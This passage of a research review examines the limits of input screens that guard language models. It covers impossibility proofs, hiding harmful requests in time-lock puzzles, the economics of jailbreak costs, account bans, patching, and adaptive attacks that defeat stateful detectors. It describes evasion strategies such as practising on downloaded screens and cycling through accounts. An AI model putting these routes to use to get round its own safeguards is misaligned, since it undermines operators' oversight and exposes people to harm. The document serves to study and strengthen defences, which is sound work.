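A success rate against an "adaptive attack" means little without the conditions behind it. A reader needs to know at least:

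- what the attacker knew about the screen and the guarded model, and whether they could run either one privately;
- how many queries they made and how much computing or human time they used, including on failed attempts;
- what they saw after each attempt, such as a score, an alarm, a refusal or the model's full output;
- how many harmless inputs the whole system refused at the same threshold, and what kind of inputs those were;
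- how the same attack did with the same budget when the screen was off.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, on more than one dataset. They also ask defenders to publish their code and to show that the defence holds against an attacker who knows about it. Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them.

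Leaving failed searches out of a test's results can make a screen look much easier to beat. The median of 82 queries for PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded, which were 49% of all scenarios. With the failures included, the median is above the limit of 800 queries, roughly ten times as high.

Success rates from open competitions can mislead because skilled people and beginners submit different numbers of attempts. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard running than without it. On one Gemini model, 23.8% succeeded with it and 9.3% without. A detector that only blocks inputs can't make an injection work better, so the difference presumably comes from who took part and how often they tried. The share of scenarios that anyone solved, and how much effort that took, would be more informative.

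Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks sometimes exploited the automated grader without achieving the real goal, so they checked the successes by hand. Luck also affects a single search, and they expect that several independent runs would have broken more of the defences. A test in which every attack fails is therefore only as convincing as the effort put into the attacks, so they want defenders to give outside experts full details of the defence and let them try to break it.

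## What has been proved about the limits of detection and filtering

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible attack, or every screen of a certain kind, as long as its assumptions hold. Two proofs apply to screens. The first shows that detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The second shows that no screen much weaker than the language model it guards can come with a guarantee that holds for all models.

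### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that noticing that someone has tampered with an image and working out what it originally showed are almost equivalent tasks if computing time is unlimited, even though the first seems easier. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input, so an image classifier with an input screen in front of it counts as one.

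Let *ε* be the largest change an attacker may make. A detector is robust at distance *ε* for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within *ε*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A classifier can't reject anything, so a robust one has to label every altered version correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at *ε* into a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2, with no more errors than the detector:

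1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within *ε*/2 of the input for a point the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.

If the attacker moved the image by at most *ε*/2, the original is within *ε*/2 of the altered version. A robust detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an accepted point. That point may not be the original, but it is at most *ε*/2 from the altered image and so at most *ε* from the original. Any point the detector accepts within *ε* of the original has the correct label.

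For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, the originals are 10 (label A) and 13 (label B), and *ε* is 2. The detector assigns label A to inputs from 9.5 to 10.5 and label B to inputs from 12.5 to 13.5, and it rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 2 because it never assigns B between 8 and 12 or A between 11 and 15.

An attacker who can move a number by 1 changes 10 to 11, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from 10 to 12. In that range, the detector accepts only numbers up to 10.5, so the classifier correctly returns A. If the attacker could move the number by 1.8, to 11.8, the detector would still reject it, but the classifier would search from 10.8 to 12.8, find only numbers with label B, and return the wrong answer. This is why the classifier's guarantee covers only half the distance.

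The same argument also shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at *ε* by rejecting any input with a differently labelled neighbour within *ε*/2. If computing time is ignored, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the distance at which a defence can be robust.

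### Twelve implausible claims

The search is easy when inputs are points on a number line, but infeasible when they are images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each could take only three settings, the number of images to check would have more than 1,400 digits. No known method reliably shortens the search when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr argues that the result is still useful for checking published claims. His classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the results are wrong.

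He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors to find the lowest accuracy its results implied. He then compared that figure with the accuracy of the best classifier he knew of against changes half as large. Some of the comparisons:

| Images | Largest change the detector should withstand | Detector's implied accuracy | Best classifier at half that change |
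|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Straight-line distance of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% of each colour value's range | At least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 4% of each colour value's range | At least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than any known. One detector supposedly withstood changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

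The check can't prove a claim false, because unlimited searching might help classifiers more than expected. But the factor of two fits the few defences whose robustness researchers have proved. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier was provably right on 39% of images when each colour value could change by about 1.6% of its range, and a detector was provably robust on 37% when the changes could be twice as large.

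Tramèr's theorem applies to a detector whose training ends before the attack. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, studied defences that also learn from the incoming images, altered or not, before labelling them. In theory, being able to reject inputs lets such a defence tolerate changes three times as large, although the procedure sometimes fails to find a suitable detector. Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier against changes of the same size. A stricter comparison, suggested by Tramèr's result, is with a classifier facing changes half as large, for which he gives a figure of about 79%. The method also learns from a batch of inputs, while a chatbot's screen has to judge each request as it arrives.

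### Text has no agreed distance

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. It also requires every attack to start from an original input and stay close to it. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of a patch stuck on an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

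The theorem doesn't directly limit language-model screens, because there is no agreed distance within which a text should keep its label. Counting changed characters gives a valid distance, but it doesn't track meaning. Deleting the word "not" changes only a few characters and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any harmless original.

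Researchers can instead measure distance between the internal numbers that a classifier computes from each text, because texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar numbers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies this approach to three toxicity classifiers that the researchers trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They marked out regions of harmful content and calculated exactly whether each classifier would flag every point inside. All three classifiers missed some points in every arrangement of regions they tried. But a point may not match any text a person could type, so a proven miss isn't necessarily a usable attack.

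### Requests the screen can't follow

A screen that shares none of the guarded model's weaknesses can still fail when the model understands a request that the screen doesn't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how bad this comprehension gap can be in the worst case. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

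In this setting, the screen's developer can send the guarded model any number of prompts while training the screen, but the screen has no access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. The harmless prompts must be varied, and the screen must accept nearly all of them.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such puzzles exist, but they haven't proved it.

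Ball and colleagues show how to construct an altered version of any language model that can give harmful answers, along with a source of harmless-looking prompts that conceal a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle. The altered model has time to solve the puzzle, so it recovers the request and answers it. A screen without that much time can do barely better than guessing which prompts contain a hidden request. The altered model behaves exactly like the original on almost all ordinary prompts, so everyday use would rarely reveal the change.

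The theorem applies only to screens that are much faster than the model. If the model takes about *t* steps, the theorem covers screens that take far fewer than *t*^*c* steps, where *c* is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover screens that took far fewer than a million steps, but not one that took a billion. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's own, but their theorem supports that only if *c* is close to 1.

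Ball and colleagues argue that real screens are much weaker than the models they guard, noting that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. But the proof depends on how many steps the screen and the model can each take in sequence, which isn't the same as size. Even a screen as large as the model could take fewer steps if it classified the input immediately while the model worked through a long chain of reasoning.

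### Some models or every model

The theorem proves that there are models no fast screen can protect, but not that this is true of every model. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) blurs this difference, and the article claims that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

A regulator might want a screen that is guaranteed to work on any company's model without access to the model's internals. One unprotectable model rules out that guarantee. But a company choosing a screen for its own model needs it to work only on that model, which presumably nobody built to look for hidden puzzles.

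Ball and colleagues admit that their altered model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They give the example of a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed artificial until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. Experiments also show that current models can follow some disguised requests that weaker screens miss. The evidence that the comprehension gap is a practical concern comes from these experiments, since the theorem only covers a model built to have the gap.

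Ball and colleagues also proved a stronger result for models that cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, no screen that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the concealed prompts, even if the screen is more powerful than the model. This result matters more for sabotaged models than for ordinary jailbreaks.

### A stronger screen or a stricter one

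The main theorem doesn't apply if the screen is as capable as the model it guards, because there is then no gap between what the two can understand. Ball and colleagues ask why an operator with such a screen would keep the guarded model, and how the operator would make sure that the screen itself was safe.

The first question has a good answer, because two equally capable models can do different jobs. An operator can train the screen to be strict without making the guarded model less helpful. The second question is harder, because a capable screen may have its own weaknesses or share some with the guarded model.

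Probes use far less compute than a second full-sized model, and they read the guarded model's activations, which the theorem assumes a screen can't do. But a probe can use only what the model has computed so far, so one that checks the input before the model starts writing could miss a request that the model reconstructs later.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to block anything the screen can't interpret. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the concealed prompts in the proof look just like ordinary ones. It should work better against cruder disguises, since a weak screen can often detect that a text is unusual even when it can't interpret it.

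This rule would block many honest users. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a service with a million requests, 2% of the harmless requests contain unusual code, technical notation or a language the screen handles badly. The rule would wrongly refuse about 20,000 requests to stop at most 100 attacks. Many of those users would have come to the stronger model because weaker ones couldn't handle their requests. The operator could instead send the doubtful 2% to a full-sized screen. If checking a request cost as much as answering it, this would add about 2% to the cost of the service.

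Existing screens already refuse many harmless inputs without such a rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in one curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On prompt injections, it flagged only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. The paper attributes this to Llama Guard having learned to recognise harmful content, which only partly overlaps with an agent breaking its operator's rules. More suitable training data might reduce that failure, and neither theorem rules this out.

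### No guarantee doesn't mean an easy attack

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to attack a real model. The easiest working attack could take five minutes or five months, and either would be consistent with the proof. Against the altered model, creating a concealed prompt takes only about as much computing as creating an ordinary one.

A simple filter can hold up well if its task is narrow enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an output filter that checked each response against a fixed list of secrets. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter didn't need to analyse the prompt or what led the model to output a secret. An input screen can't rely on a list like this, because people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways.

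Partial protection can also be useful on broader tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on AI systems that act in simulated physical environments. Every guardrail substantially reduced the rate at which attacks led to hazardous behaviour, and even the weakest brought it down to about 36%. The most protective guardrail was also the least usable and made the system take about 4.5 times as long to run. Some of these guardrails check actions as well as inputs, so the figures don't measure input screening alone.

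### The 2026 follow-up on bounded filtering

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that a filter cannot eliminate all harmful responses if it can query the model only a limited number of times before choosing a response. They start from the observation that safety training often makes harmful responses less likely without making them impossible.

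If each response is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *q* responses are all harmful with probability *p*^*q*. When that happens, a filter that must choose one of them has no safe option. An input screen can refuse to answer, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Dutt and colleagues also offer a cryptographic argument, which, like the one by Ball and colleagues, shows only that some hard cases exist. Dutt and colleagues only sketch the proofs of their results.

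In their experiments, more queries lowered the harmful rate, but with diminishing returns. With the simplest filter, the rate for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, the rates were 24%, 12% and 9%. The researchers call the remaining level a harm floor.

The limited number of queries doesn't explain these floors. If each response from the Llama model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 responses would be harmful for only about one prompt in a million. So either the filter selected harmful responses when safe ones were available, or the model responded harmfully to some prompts almost every time. The first explanation is plausible because this filter scored responses by keywords. The researchers also used keywords to decide what counted as harmful. Dutt and colleagues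 acknowledge that their labels and prompts are limited, and they don't claim that existing systems are inevitably unsafe.

### Different but weaker

A screen that differs from the guarded model is often much smaller. A small encoder trained on its own data may avoid some of the model's mistakes, but it will also receive requests that the model can interpret and the encoder can't. A screen fine-tuned from the guarded model can interpret most of what the model can, but it may have inherited the same weaknesses.

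Suppose 100 attacks work on the guarded model. Of these, 15 fool the fine-tuned screen, which blocks the rest. Only 5 fool the small encoder, but it lets through another 20 because it can't interpret them. The encoder therefore lets through 25 attacks in total, compared with the fine-tuned screen's 15, even though it shares fewer of the model's mistakes. If it failed to interpret only 5, it would let through 10 and be the better choice. Either count could change once attackers discover the gap and exploit it more often.

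A screen can differ from the model it guards without being weaker, for example if an operator pays for a large one from another developer. The small encoders that failed against adaptive attacks in the previous section had different architectures from the guarded models and were also less capable, so those tests can't separate the benefit of being different from the harm of being weaker.

The comprehension gap can also widen when an operator upgrades the guarded model but leaves the screen unchanged, because the new model may understand requests that the old one would have misread. A screen that was good enough for the old model therefore needs testing again with the new one.

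## What it means to raise the cost of an attack

None of these proofs rules out a more modest argument for screening, which is that an imperfect screen still makes attacks harder. According to this argument, a screen blocks many of the inputs that would otherwise have worked, so the remaining ones take more time, skill or money to find. Some attackers would then give up, which would reduce harm even though a determined person could still get through.

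The first step is sound, and the second holds for attackers who guess. Attackers who use the screen itself to search for inputs that pass it, as in the tests on prompt-injection detectors, can avoid much of the extra work. The other two steps depend on how much attackers are willing to spend and what they do after giving up.

### From extra time to less harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned this argument into a calculation. They consider novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who attempt harmful projects that take more than two weeks. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long it spends evading the safeguards. The developer adds this time to the time the project would take with an unprotected model.

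Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests per day and needs *E*(*r*) days of evasion to get *r* requests answered. Safeguards then increase the time they need to reach a given chance of success from *r*/*Q* days to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The benefit comes from the people who give up during the delay.

Suppose 100 people start such a project each year, and everyone who finishes succeeds. The project takes 120 days without AI, 60 days with an unprotected model and 90 days with a protected one. If 15 of the 100 would keep going for at least 120 days, 25 for at least 90 days and 40 for at least 60 days, the unprotected model raises the number of successes from 15 to 40, and the safeguards bring it back down to 25. The safeguards can't bring it below 15, because those 15 people would finish without the model.

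Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The least certain is probably the estimate of how long people would keep trying, which comes from surveying experts.

Attackers who give up on one model may also switch to another. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking leading models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they warn that attackers can shop around. An attacker therefore only has to pay for breaking the model that is cheapest to break among those good enough for the job. A strong screen helps most when it guards an ability that weakly protected models don't have.

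A draft scale from Anthropic for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks makes a similar comparison, basing part of the rating on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. In one of its examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

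### Four kinds of cost

A screen can make an attack more expensive in several ways, and they respond differently when attackers share what they find.

| Cost | Who pays it | What happens when attackers share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an attack that works | Whoever looks for it | Falls for each person as more people share |
| Using it on each request | Every attacker, every time | Stays the same, unless someone automates the work |
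| Getting worse answers | Every attacker | Stays the same |
| Being noticed | Every attacker | Can rise, because wider use leaves more evidence |

The measurements by Clymer and colleagues can separate the first two costs. The time spent on evasion jumps once and then barely grows with further requests if the red team finds a universal jailbreak, but it keeps climbing if they need a new trick for every request.

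*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of models' answers by up to 92%, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. A wrong answer usually sets a novice back more than an expert, since the novice may not notice the mistake until the project fails.

Anthropic's scale includes some of the same factors. Besides capability gain, it rates how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and how much effort is needed to turn it into a working attack. It has no separate rating for the attacker's risk of being noticed.

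### What sharing does to the finding cost

If *N* people share an attack that took *F* hours to find, and each request takes *u* extra hours, an attacker who makes *m* requests pays

*F*/*N* + *mu*

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures for *F*. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and over 7 hours to break another released six months later. The systems may have differed in more than their screening, so these figures are only an example.

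Someone working alone needs nearly seven more hours to find a working attack. If 1,000 people share the attack, each person's share of the search time rises from 0.6 seconds to about 25 seconds, which is too little to make anyone abandon a project that takes months.

Sharing a disguise doesn't reduce the effort each use takes. If a disguise takes two minutes to apply and a project needs 200 answers, every attacker spends 6 hours and 40 minutes applying it, almost as long as the whole search. An operator who expects attackers to share should therefore try to make each use slower or riskier, as well as make the first success harder to find.

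*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies similar reasoning to criminals who want money. An attack is worth the profit per use times the number of uses, minus the one-time cost of finding it. Popular software makes a good target because an attack on ten million users doesn't cost a thousand times as much to develop as an attack on ten thousand. Popular screens may have the same problem, since an attack developed on one downloaded copy could work against every operator who installed that screen.

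### Closing accounts

An operator can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts that trigger too many blocks. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, the attempts are independent, and the operator closes an account at its fifth block. The chance that the first five attempts all fail is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one attempt passes before the account is closed is about 9.6%. On average, the attacker needs roughly ten accounts to get one attempt through.

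An attack takes 50 attempts on average whether or not accounts are closed, so the effect of closing them depends on how hard it is to open another. If that takes one minute and a new email address, ten accounts take ten minutes. If it requires proof of identity, most people would run out of accounts long before the tenth. Clymer and colleagues suggest having a separate red team measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks, then counting each ban as that much extra time.

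Banning an account after five blocked attempts works best against attackers who have no reliable method. Someone who needs 200 answers and has a 2% chance on each attempt would make about 10,000 attempts and lose around 1,960 accounts. Someone with a jailbreak that passes 95% of the time would trigger about ten blocks getting the same 200 answers and lose two accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals. If an attacker learned enough from each refusal to double their chance of success, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, they would have about a 51% chance of succeeding with the first account instead of 9.6%. Attackers who only try small variations of the same failed prompt have less than a 9.6% chance. In the extreme case, their chance after five attempts is still 2%.

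Practice helps the attacker even more. Someone who has practised on a downloaded copy of the screen, or on a similar system with no account limits, might have a 60% chance of getting through on each attempt. They would then have a 99% chance of getting through before the fifth block, and the operator would have little evidence from the practice.

The rule also punishes honest users. A security researcher whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked 10% of the time would reach five blocks after about 50 of them. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe an operator that first issues a warning and a temporary suspension, and has a person review the worst cases before reporting anyone to the authorities. Anthropic likewise says it investigates patterns of violations before taking further action on accounts.

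### When one answer is enough

Closing an account after the harm has happened doesn't help much. A prompt injection may need to succeed only once to make an agent send a private file to an attacker. *Security Without Detection* (2025), which proposes a cost-based defence for internet-connected devices, acknowledges that its method doesn't deter an attack that works in one shot, because it relies on attackers having to come back repeatedly.

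Defenders of screens reply that many of the most harmful projects require answers to many questions. This is why Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. They add that the answers must give specific details, not just general knowledge, to help a non-expert much, so an attack that produces one alarming answer isn't enough.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, relies on the same reasoning. After consulting biosecurity experts, the company concluded that most of the ways AI could add to these risks involve long processes and repeated interactions. It says its screens aren't meant to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts.

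The reply is weaker for hacking. Anthropic's scale lets assessors rate a jailbreak as more severe because of a single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Clymer and colleagues also admit that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause great harm.

### Patching shared attacks

Once an attack is public, the operator can train the screen to block it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations of each example, aimed at different harmful goals. The researchers trained the screen, Llama Guard 2, on these variations and on harmless requests, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

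The success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies then fell by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of attacks that used altered versions of those strategies fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% after training on the original examples alone and about 1.3% after training on the full set of variations.

This is good evidence that a patch can block more than the exact prompt it was made for. But the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance and didn't search for new attacks against the patched screen. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may find ways around it. They also took the harmless requests for training the screen and the requests for measuring its refusals from the same collection of conversations, so patches could cause more false alarms on other traffic.

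Anthropic adopted this technique in 2025, aiming to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a screen that treats unusual inputs as possible new attacks and learns from them. The screen blocked every test attack after a median of two updates. It then scored 85% on familiar inputs, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, compared with 80% for Llama Guard after the same kind of training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors live traffic for new jailbreaks and for harmful topics that a small working screen doesn't cover. The system has used what it finds to update the screen in six rounds.

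Patches can damage other behaviour, so operators have to test them before release. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed jailbreaks to measure this damage when developers patch a model's internal activations, but it doesn't test patches to separate screening classifiers.

### How long an attack lasts

Patching a jailbreak forces attackers to find a new one. Suppose each jailbreak lasts ten days and an attacker's project takes 90 days. At seven hours per search, someone working alone needs nine searches, or 63 hours. If 1,000 people share the work, each spends less than four minutes on average, provided that somebody keeps finding replacements. Patching alone therefore doesn't restore the effort that sharing saves attackers.

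But sharing an attack also makes it easier for the operator to discover. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it rewards people who report them. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer also buy jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If five people share an attack that took seven hours to find and keep it secret, the effort averages 84 minutes each, and the attack may work for months. If they post it publicly, the average falls to almost nothing, but the attack may stop working within days.

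Old attacks can also make new ones faster to find. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch them, but found they could adapt the underlying methods. If each replacement takes one hour instead of seven, the lone attacker's total falls from 63 hours to 15.

Developers can find unpublished attacks in their logs. Anthropic says it runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations to identify jailbreaks. These classifiers can be slower and more expensive than an input screen because no user is waiting for an answer, but they run too late to block answers the model has already given.

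Whether that delay matters depends on the project. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that responded within one month would have been fast enough in that case, but not if the attack let someone cause serious harm within a few days.

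Input screening doesn't work if the attacker can download the guarded model. They can run it without the screen, and the developer can't patch their copy.

### Cheap automated searches

Measuring an attack in hours of expert work can be misleading if a computer can do the work overnight. Timm and colleagues estimated that an automated search could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58, which would deter almost nobody. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so automation doesn't make every system cheap to attack. But an operator can't assume that a search that takes a person seven hours will always be expensive.

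*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues more generally that AI reduces the time and effort needed for attacks, and expects the benefits to reach attackers sooner than defenders. Screens have one advantage against automated searches, which tend to trigger many blocks. If an operator closed each account at its fifth block, a search with 700 blocked attempts would use up 140 accounts, unless the attacker could run the search on a downloaded copy of the screen.

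Defenders can automate too, as Peng and colleagues did when they generated variations of an attack. But any measurement of how hard a system is to break applies only to the attack methods available at the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that his team responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. He also called the time needed to break a system "a pretty rough metric".

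### Which attackers the claim covers

Raising the cost does little against a government or a wealthy criminal group, which can hire experts and wait. It may even encourage them to develop new attacks. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a mathematical study of mobile-network security, shows that a stronger defence reduces the number of attackers who can profit from known methods, but increases what the most capable ones would gain from inventing a new one. Suppose a known method is worth $80,000 to a group and a new one would be worth $100,000, so the group would pay up to $20,000 to develop it. If a better screen cuts the value of the known method to $10,000, the group would pay up to $90,000.

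The cost argument is strongest for individuals and small groups with limited money and technical skill, working on projects that need many reliable answers over weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues call roughly this group novices, and Anthropic also designed its 2025 safeguards with people of basic technical background in mind. Even for them, the argument holds only if they have no equally useful model that is easier to attack, no private copy of the screen to practise on, and no steady supply of working jailbreaks from someone more skilled.

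A screen can still do some good even if capable attackers eventually get past it. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it easily. The benefit depends on how people use that time. For example, they could fix vulnerable software before attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws.

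## How much screening has raised the cost of attack in tests

Researchers first measured how much extra work screening creates for attackers by testing image classifiers with a screen that looks at more than one input at a time. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier usually has to send it many slightly different versions of one image to find an alteration that works. Each version may look innocent by itself, but a long run of nearly identical images from one customer is suspicious.

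### Watching for repeated queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that detects accounts submitting many similar images. The system stores each account's recent images as short lists of numbers, produced by a network trained to give similar-looking images similar numbers. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar images in the account's history and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

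They measured an attacker's cost by how many alarms an attack set off before it succeeded, since each alarm meant opening another account. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Alarms per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, estimates which changes help | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Unmodified, follows the border between labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
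| Best attack designed for the defence | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

Both unmodified attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is the fastest the system can react because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The adapted attack set off an alarm about every 138 queries.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the time and money an attacker would need to keep using a single account, assuming the attacker always knew when the next alarm was coming. If the system stored each query for 100 hours, avoiding 97 alarms would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, those queries would cost roughly $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence.

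These estimates matter only if new accounts are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumed that attackers could open accounts freely and share progress between them. Its system compares each image with everyone's recent queries and rejects close matches instead of closing accounts. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. Attackers who carried on after detection never succeeded, whereas under the 2019 defence they succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

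Li and colleagues also report that the 2019 defence flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack. A system that raises an alarm every 51 queries and then starts again can't flag more than 2%, but one alarm is enough to hinder attackers if it makes them lose an account that is hard to replace.

### What happened when attackers adapted

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four of these monitoring systems with attacks that adjust to the defence as they run. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

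One of the study's attacks on Blacklight went from never succeeding on CIFAR-10 to succeeding 99% of the time. Successful attempts took an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against an undefended classifier. The monitoring therefore forced the attacker to make about 70% more queries, which would cost less than a dollar extra. The largest extra cost in the study was about $18, for an attacker on ImageNet who saw only labels and was trying to make the classifier output a specific wrong label.

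When the researchers tightened Blacklight's threshold to catch more attacks, its false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they ran Blacklight together with a second monitoring system, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

Feng and colleagues beat the 2019 defence with standard, non-adaptive attacks. They opened a new account whenever one was closed, and succeeded at least 98% of the time with between 2 and 21 accounts. The number of accounts was roughly each attack's query count divided by 51. The defence was reacting as quickly as it had in 2019, but attacks by then needed far fewer queries.

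Some of these attackers had an easier task than the earlier ones, because they could see the classifier's scores or would accept any wrong label. In two of the attacks, the attacker saw only labels and aimed for a specific wrong one. Those attacks needed 19 and 21 accounts and are the fairest comparison with the earlier 97 accounts, although they used a different measure of how far an image could change.

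The same approach may work on text. In a small test, Blacklight reduced the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack brought the rate back to 78%. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which might be too many if the text still has to make sense.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of stateful defenses can detect at a given false-positive rate. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) adds that measuring this trade-off between detection and false positives reliably requires an adaptive attacker.

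A newer detector may do better. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the attack from Feng and colleagues could still beat its system, but only by adding so much noise that the altered image was of little use. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would face the same problem, but this is a prediction, and Blacklight's designers were also confident that their system would withstand attackers who adapted.

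### A prototype that nobody fully broke

Researchers usually measure how hard a chatbot is to attack by counting the hours people spend on red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They count hours because a person can often carry out the attack by hand, and because there is no pixel distance to measure as there is in attacks on images.

For the first large test of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They tried to find one jailbreak that would get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the input and another the output. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90%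 interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

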